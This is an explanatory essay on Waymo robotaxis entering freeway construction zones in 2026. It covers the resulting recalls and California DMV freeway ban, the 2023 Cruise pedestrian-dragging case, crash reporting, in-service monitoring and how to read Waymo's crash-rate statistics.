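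On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger whose robotaxi drove through roadworks that month. He said he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up. He and his fiancée thought they were going to die.

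The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, one day after the incursions. Waymo's Safety Board, a separate internal body, decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and the company reported it to NHTSA on 12 June, within the legal deadline. The recall covered all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver.

When NHTSA received the first version of the report, the remedy was not yet available and the restriction was the only protection in force. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and finished on 29 June. The update improved the recognition of freeway construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made a car slow down if it detected that it might be in one. The company also changed how it identified planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one.

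Waymo's report gives 25 June as the start of the return to freeways. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives July, starting in Phoenix on the 29th, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* also gives July. The dates may refer to different events, since a company can send cars onto freeways before it sells rides there.

### Perception, mapping or planning

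Each possible cause of these incursions needs a different fix. If the network fails to recognise cones and closure signs, engineers need more labelled examples of them. If the company did not know about a planned closure, it needs better information from road authorities. If the car recognised the closure but entered anyway to avoid something else, the fault is in planning, and more training images of cones would not help.

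| Events in 2026 | Fault as Waymo described it | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramps, April | Cars did not recognise closure signs for planned roadworks | Perception, and probably the map or the closure list |
| Bay Area lanes, May | Cars gave other hazards too much priority "and/or" failed to recognise the roadworks | Planning, perception or both |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn | Cars recognised closed lanes improperly and failed to avoid them | Perception and probably planning |
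| Flooded roads, spring | Cars detected a flooded lane and slowed but did not stop | Planning |
| Officer's hand signals, 8 May | Car obeyed a signal to stop, then moved off when traffic hid the officer | Memory of earlier detections |

The "and/or" in the May description makes it impossible to tell how many of the seven cars had a perception error. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it blank in both versions of the report. The remedy is better evidence of the cause. Waymo changed both recognition and priorities, so its engineers presumably found fault with both.

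The boundary is also unclear in principle. Cones that close a freeway lane can stand far enough apart for a car to pass between them. A detector might report every cone's position correctly while the software fails to infer that the row closes the lane. An engineer who scored only the detections would find no error, even though the module's description of the scene omitted the lane closure.

Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" about the autumn events and links it to the November recall report. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese account of the same filing, adds that the closures involved cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Perception therefore contributed to the autumn events, but the filing does not establish that it was the only cause.

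By contrast, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in how the car responds to a correct detection. On faster roads, the car may slow but not stop after it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. Retraining the detector would not have fixed this defect.

The hand-signal case resembles the Tempe crash, in which Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions. According to Tiền Phong, the Waymo car recognised the officer's signal and stopped at the line, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of him. When the junction ahead looked empty, the car set off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. The car did not keep obeying the signal while the officer was out of sight. Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report, dates the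 collision to 8 May and the completion of the software remedy to 6 November, almost six months later.

### The software fix that did not hold

Between 1 October and 6 November, eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes. Three of them were apparently the cars that drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. On 6 November, another car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all lanes, so that debris could be cleared. Freedom Bunker reports that several officers had to block the car with their cruisers to keep it back, and that the Highway Patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

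On 6 November, Waymo changed the cars' approved scope of operation to reduce their exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, three more cars entered freeway lanes marked closed with cones. Waymo says none of the eleven entries caused a collision or injury.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day. The restriction became public on 17 November. Two days later, Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 cars with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

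Waymo's recall reports do not support its description of the November episodes as "largely isolated incidents" (quoted in Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The reports list 13 entries in the spring and 11 in the autumn, and 18 of the 24 seem to have happened on only four days.

The clustering is typical of a fleet, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Unlike with human drivers, the company can respond to one car's mistake by restricting all the others. If it had barred the whole fleet from a stretch of road as soon as one car entered a closed lane there, it might have prevented up to 14 of those 18 entries. That estimate assumes that, on each day, the cars entered at the same place and far enough apart in time for the ban to take effect. Someone or something also has to detect the first entry, because a car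 that mistakes the closed lane for an open one will not report it.

Waymo's engineers may have had good reason to think in July that the update had worked. If, for example, the updated cars met 500 closed lanes over the summer and entered none, the probability of entering one could still be as high as 0.6 per cent by the 3/*n* rule. At that rate, a fleet that met 2,000 closed lanes in the autumn would enter about 12 of them, even if the software had not become any worse.

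These numbers are invented because Waymo has not published the real ones. Outsiders can count the times cars entered closures but not the times they handled closures correctly, so they cannot tell whether the June update reduced the failure rate by 90 per cent or not at all. A recall report would be far more informative if it had to include how many times the fleet encountered the hazard before and after the remedy.

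### Why only the broadest restriction worked

Taking the cars off freeways ended the incursions at once and protected road workers while engineers were still looking for the cause. The software reached the first car four weeks after the May incursions, and the fault was recurring three months after the cars returned to freeways.

Narrower restrictions were much less effective. After the Phoenix events, Waymo let cars back onto freeways once it had better information about closures, and within a month seven cars were in closed lanes in the Bay Area. The 6 November limit failed within three days. CBS News quotes the DMV as saying the November incidents occurred despite an earlier restriction and the corrective measures taken after May.

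A car can comply with a ban on freeways using a map and its own position, both of which are reliable. To comply with a ban on closed lanes, it needs either an accurate list of closures, including those that a road crew set up an hour ago, or a perception module that recognises them. If that module is what has failed, a restriction that relies on it will fail in the same places.

The flood recall followed a similar course. NHTSA records that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy, and that all affected cars had these changes by 20 April. In May, Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. Unlike a limit on driving in bad weather, a citywide pause does not depend on knowing where water has collected.

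A broad restriction is expensive, which gives a company a reason to try a narrow one first. In April, Waymo's committee began its review nine days after the first car had entered a closed ramp, and the recall report does not date the restriction that followed. In May, the committee restricted freeway driving within a day of the incursions. It also had to decide when the cars could return, and Waymo loses revenue every week they stay away. A permit authority does not have this conflict of interest, although it may be slower. The DMV acted six days after the Burlingame incursion.

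The restriction was much less disruptive than suspending the permit would have been, because Waymo continued to serve city streets, where it provides over half a million trips a week. A regulator that can remove one road type from the operational design domain is likely to act on weaker evidence, and therefore earlier, than one that can only shut down the whole service.

The restriction has no end date. Waymo has to provide evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, and the DMV will then decide whether they may return. The company still drives on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, so it can record encounters with real closures. A demonstration at a few closures that Waymo picked would repeat the mistake of the summer. The DMV could instead ask for the total number of encounters along with the failures,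 count every intervention by a specialist, and choose some of the test closures itself.

NHTSA is examining whether an earlier Waymo recall worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November the agency opened a recall query into the school-bus update because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy. Recall queries are the federal version of the cycle's last step, but this one began eleven months after the update. The agency depends on new incidents to show that a remedy has failed, so people are exposed to those incidents before the failure is known.

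### The Cruise crash and what the regulator was not told

The DMV had used its stronger power in 2023 against Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath it.

The car's software misclassified its collision with the pedestrian as a side impact. The car was programmed to clear the lane after such an impact, so it pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 mph. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that a side camera had her legs in view but that the software did not classify or track her. Pulling over is often a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but because the software had misclassified the collision, the maneuver injured her again.

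Cruise staff met officials the next day and played a video of the crash. The DMV later said that it was shown only the part up to the car's first stop and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had meant to show the whole video but had internet connection problems, and that they did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty over those reports, and in a separate criminal case it admitted submitting a false report.

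The rest of Cruise's fleet kept driving for three weeks after the crash with the same software as the car that had dragged the pedestrian. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision. If the DMV had received a full account on the first day, it could have asked whether another car would also drag someone and restricted the fleet immediately.

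The DMV's experience suggests several rules for disclosure. A company should hand over the unedited recording from well before the first impact until someone has secured the car. The written report should describe what the car did before and after the impact and how its software classified the collision. Every authority should receive the same files, and the company should preserve the exact software version the car was running before it updates the fleet. With these rules, a bad internet connection could keep the regulator from learning what happened for hours, but not for days or weeks.

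Companies can report crashes promptly. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The report allowed NHTSA to open an evaluation while the evidence was fresh.

### Crash reports and in-service monitoring

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies that operate automated vehicles to report crashes. NHTSA publishes much of the data, which has allowed newspapers and researchers to examine a company's record without its cooperation. But the order covers only crashes, so a car that drives through a construction zone at 65 mph without hitting anything need not appear in the data. The public learned of most of the autumn incursions only when Waymo filed its recall.

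Crashes are lagging indicators, because they measure harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as near misses, hard braking and entries into closed lanes, can reveal a fault earlier. If one closed-lane entry in 500 ends with a worker seriously hurt, a regulator counting entries would have recorded 24 by mid-November, when the chance that even one such injury had occurred was still less than 5 per cent.

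UN Regulation 185 requires in-service monitoring, which has a wider purpose than crash reporting. The UN guidelines that preceded it distinguish prompt reports on serious events from periodic reports on the fleet's performance. The events they list include driving outside the ODD, failing to reach a minimal risk condition when necessary, and encountering new kinds of situations that matter for safety. An authority that received such reports could have learned of the April ramp incursions before a collision or a recall. The regulation is not yet in force, so no authority has shown that it can use the reports well.

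The two systems also differ in who sees the data. Information reported under Regulation 185 goes to the approval authority, which can ask detailed questions but may not publish the answers. American crash data cover fewer kinds of events but are more open, and outsiders have found patterns in them. A good system would cover the wider range of events and publish totals.

KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that California's 2026 rules require companies to give the DMV details of any incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours for serious incidents. The rules also let local emergency officials declare an area off limits and require any driverless car already inside to leave, according to Sierra Daily News. A fire chief can therefore temporarily restrict the cars' operational design domain (ODD) without waiting for the DMV.

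Near misses are harder to count than crashes. An authority might define one as a moment when the time to collision, the distance to another road user divided by the closing speed, falls below 1.5 seconds. A car closing at 10 metres a second on a pedestrian 12 metres away has a time to collision of 1.2 seconds, so it would record a near miss. But if the perception module has missed the pedestrian, the car can't calculate a time to collision and records nothing. The count would leave out the errors that most need attention, and a car that fails to detect more pedestrians could report fewer near misses.

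Running a stronger network over stored recordings can recover some of these cases, and reports from people in or near the car also help. Police officers, road crews and passengers noticed several of the 2026 incursions without relying on the car's perception module. A public form for reporting a driverless car's behaviour, combined with a requirement that the company preserve its recording of that moment, would be cheap and would catch errors that cannot be found in the logs.

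### How a low crash rate and a recurring fault fit together

Waymo often answers criticism with its crash statistics. According to Potter, the company currently claims that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers. To calculate such figures, Waymo's researchers divide the number of crashes reported to NHTSA by the distance the cars drove without a driver, and compare the result with a human crash rate estimated from police records and traffic data for the same areas. They also allow for minor crashes that human drivers never report to the police, since Waymo has to report nearly all of its own.

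This method is reasonable, and a difference of 95 per cent is too large to be explained by small errors in the human rate. Serious crashes are rare, though, so the precise figure is uncertain. If human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over some distance and the robotaxis had one, the observed reduction would be 95 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 72 to almost 100 per cent.

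Outside researchers object that Waymo's own staff produce most of the comparisons and that only the company knows exactly where and when its cars drove. They also object that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a fleet can beat it without matching the careful and competent driver whom British law uses as its standard. Koopman and others have argued that the evidence is much weaker for deaths than for injuries. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 80 million miles, so even a fleet that drives four million miles a week needs more than a year without a death to show a lower rate, during which its software changes many times.

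In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles, limited to surface streets because that was where the cars drove without a driver. It found large reductions in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, but it provides no evidence about freeway driving, such as passing roadworks at 65 mph.

The Los Angeles Times independently analyzed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, although crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew. The falling rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show how Waymo compares with human drivers.

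The incursions are consistent with all of this. The eleven autumn entries did not affect the crash rate because no car hit anything. Even if the fault started causing crashes, the average would barely change. If a fleet has one serious crash where humans would have 20, and a roadworks fault adds one more, the reduction falls from 95 to 90 per cent. The company could still truthfully advertise that figure, but the additional victim would be a road worker, one of a small group of people who would bear nearly all of the risk from the fault.

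If the claimed reductions in crash rates are even roughly right, taking every Waymo car off city streets because of the freeway incursions would probably lead to more injuries, since many passengers would travel with human drivers instead. That is a good argument for letting the service continue, but not for letting the cars back onto freeways, because an average crash rate is almost no evidence of how they behave at a row of cones. The DMV's decision to close the freeways to them and leave the streets open is consistent with both the crash rate and the incident record.
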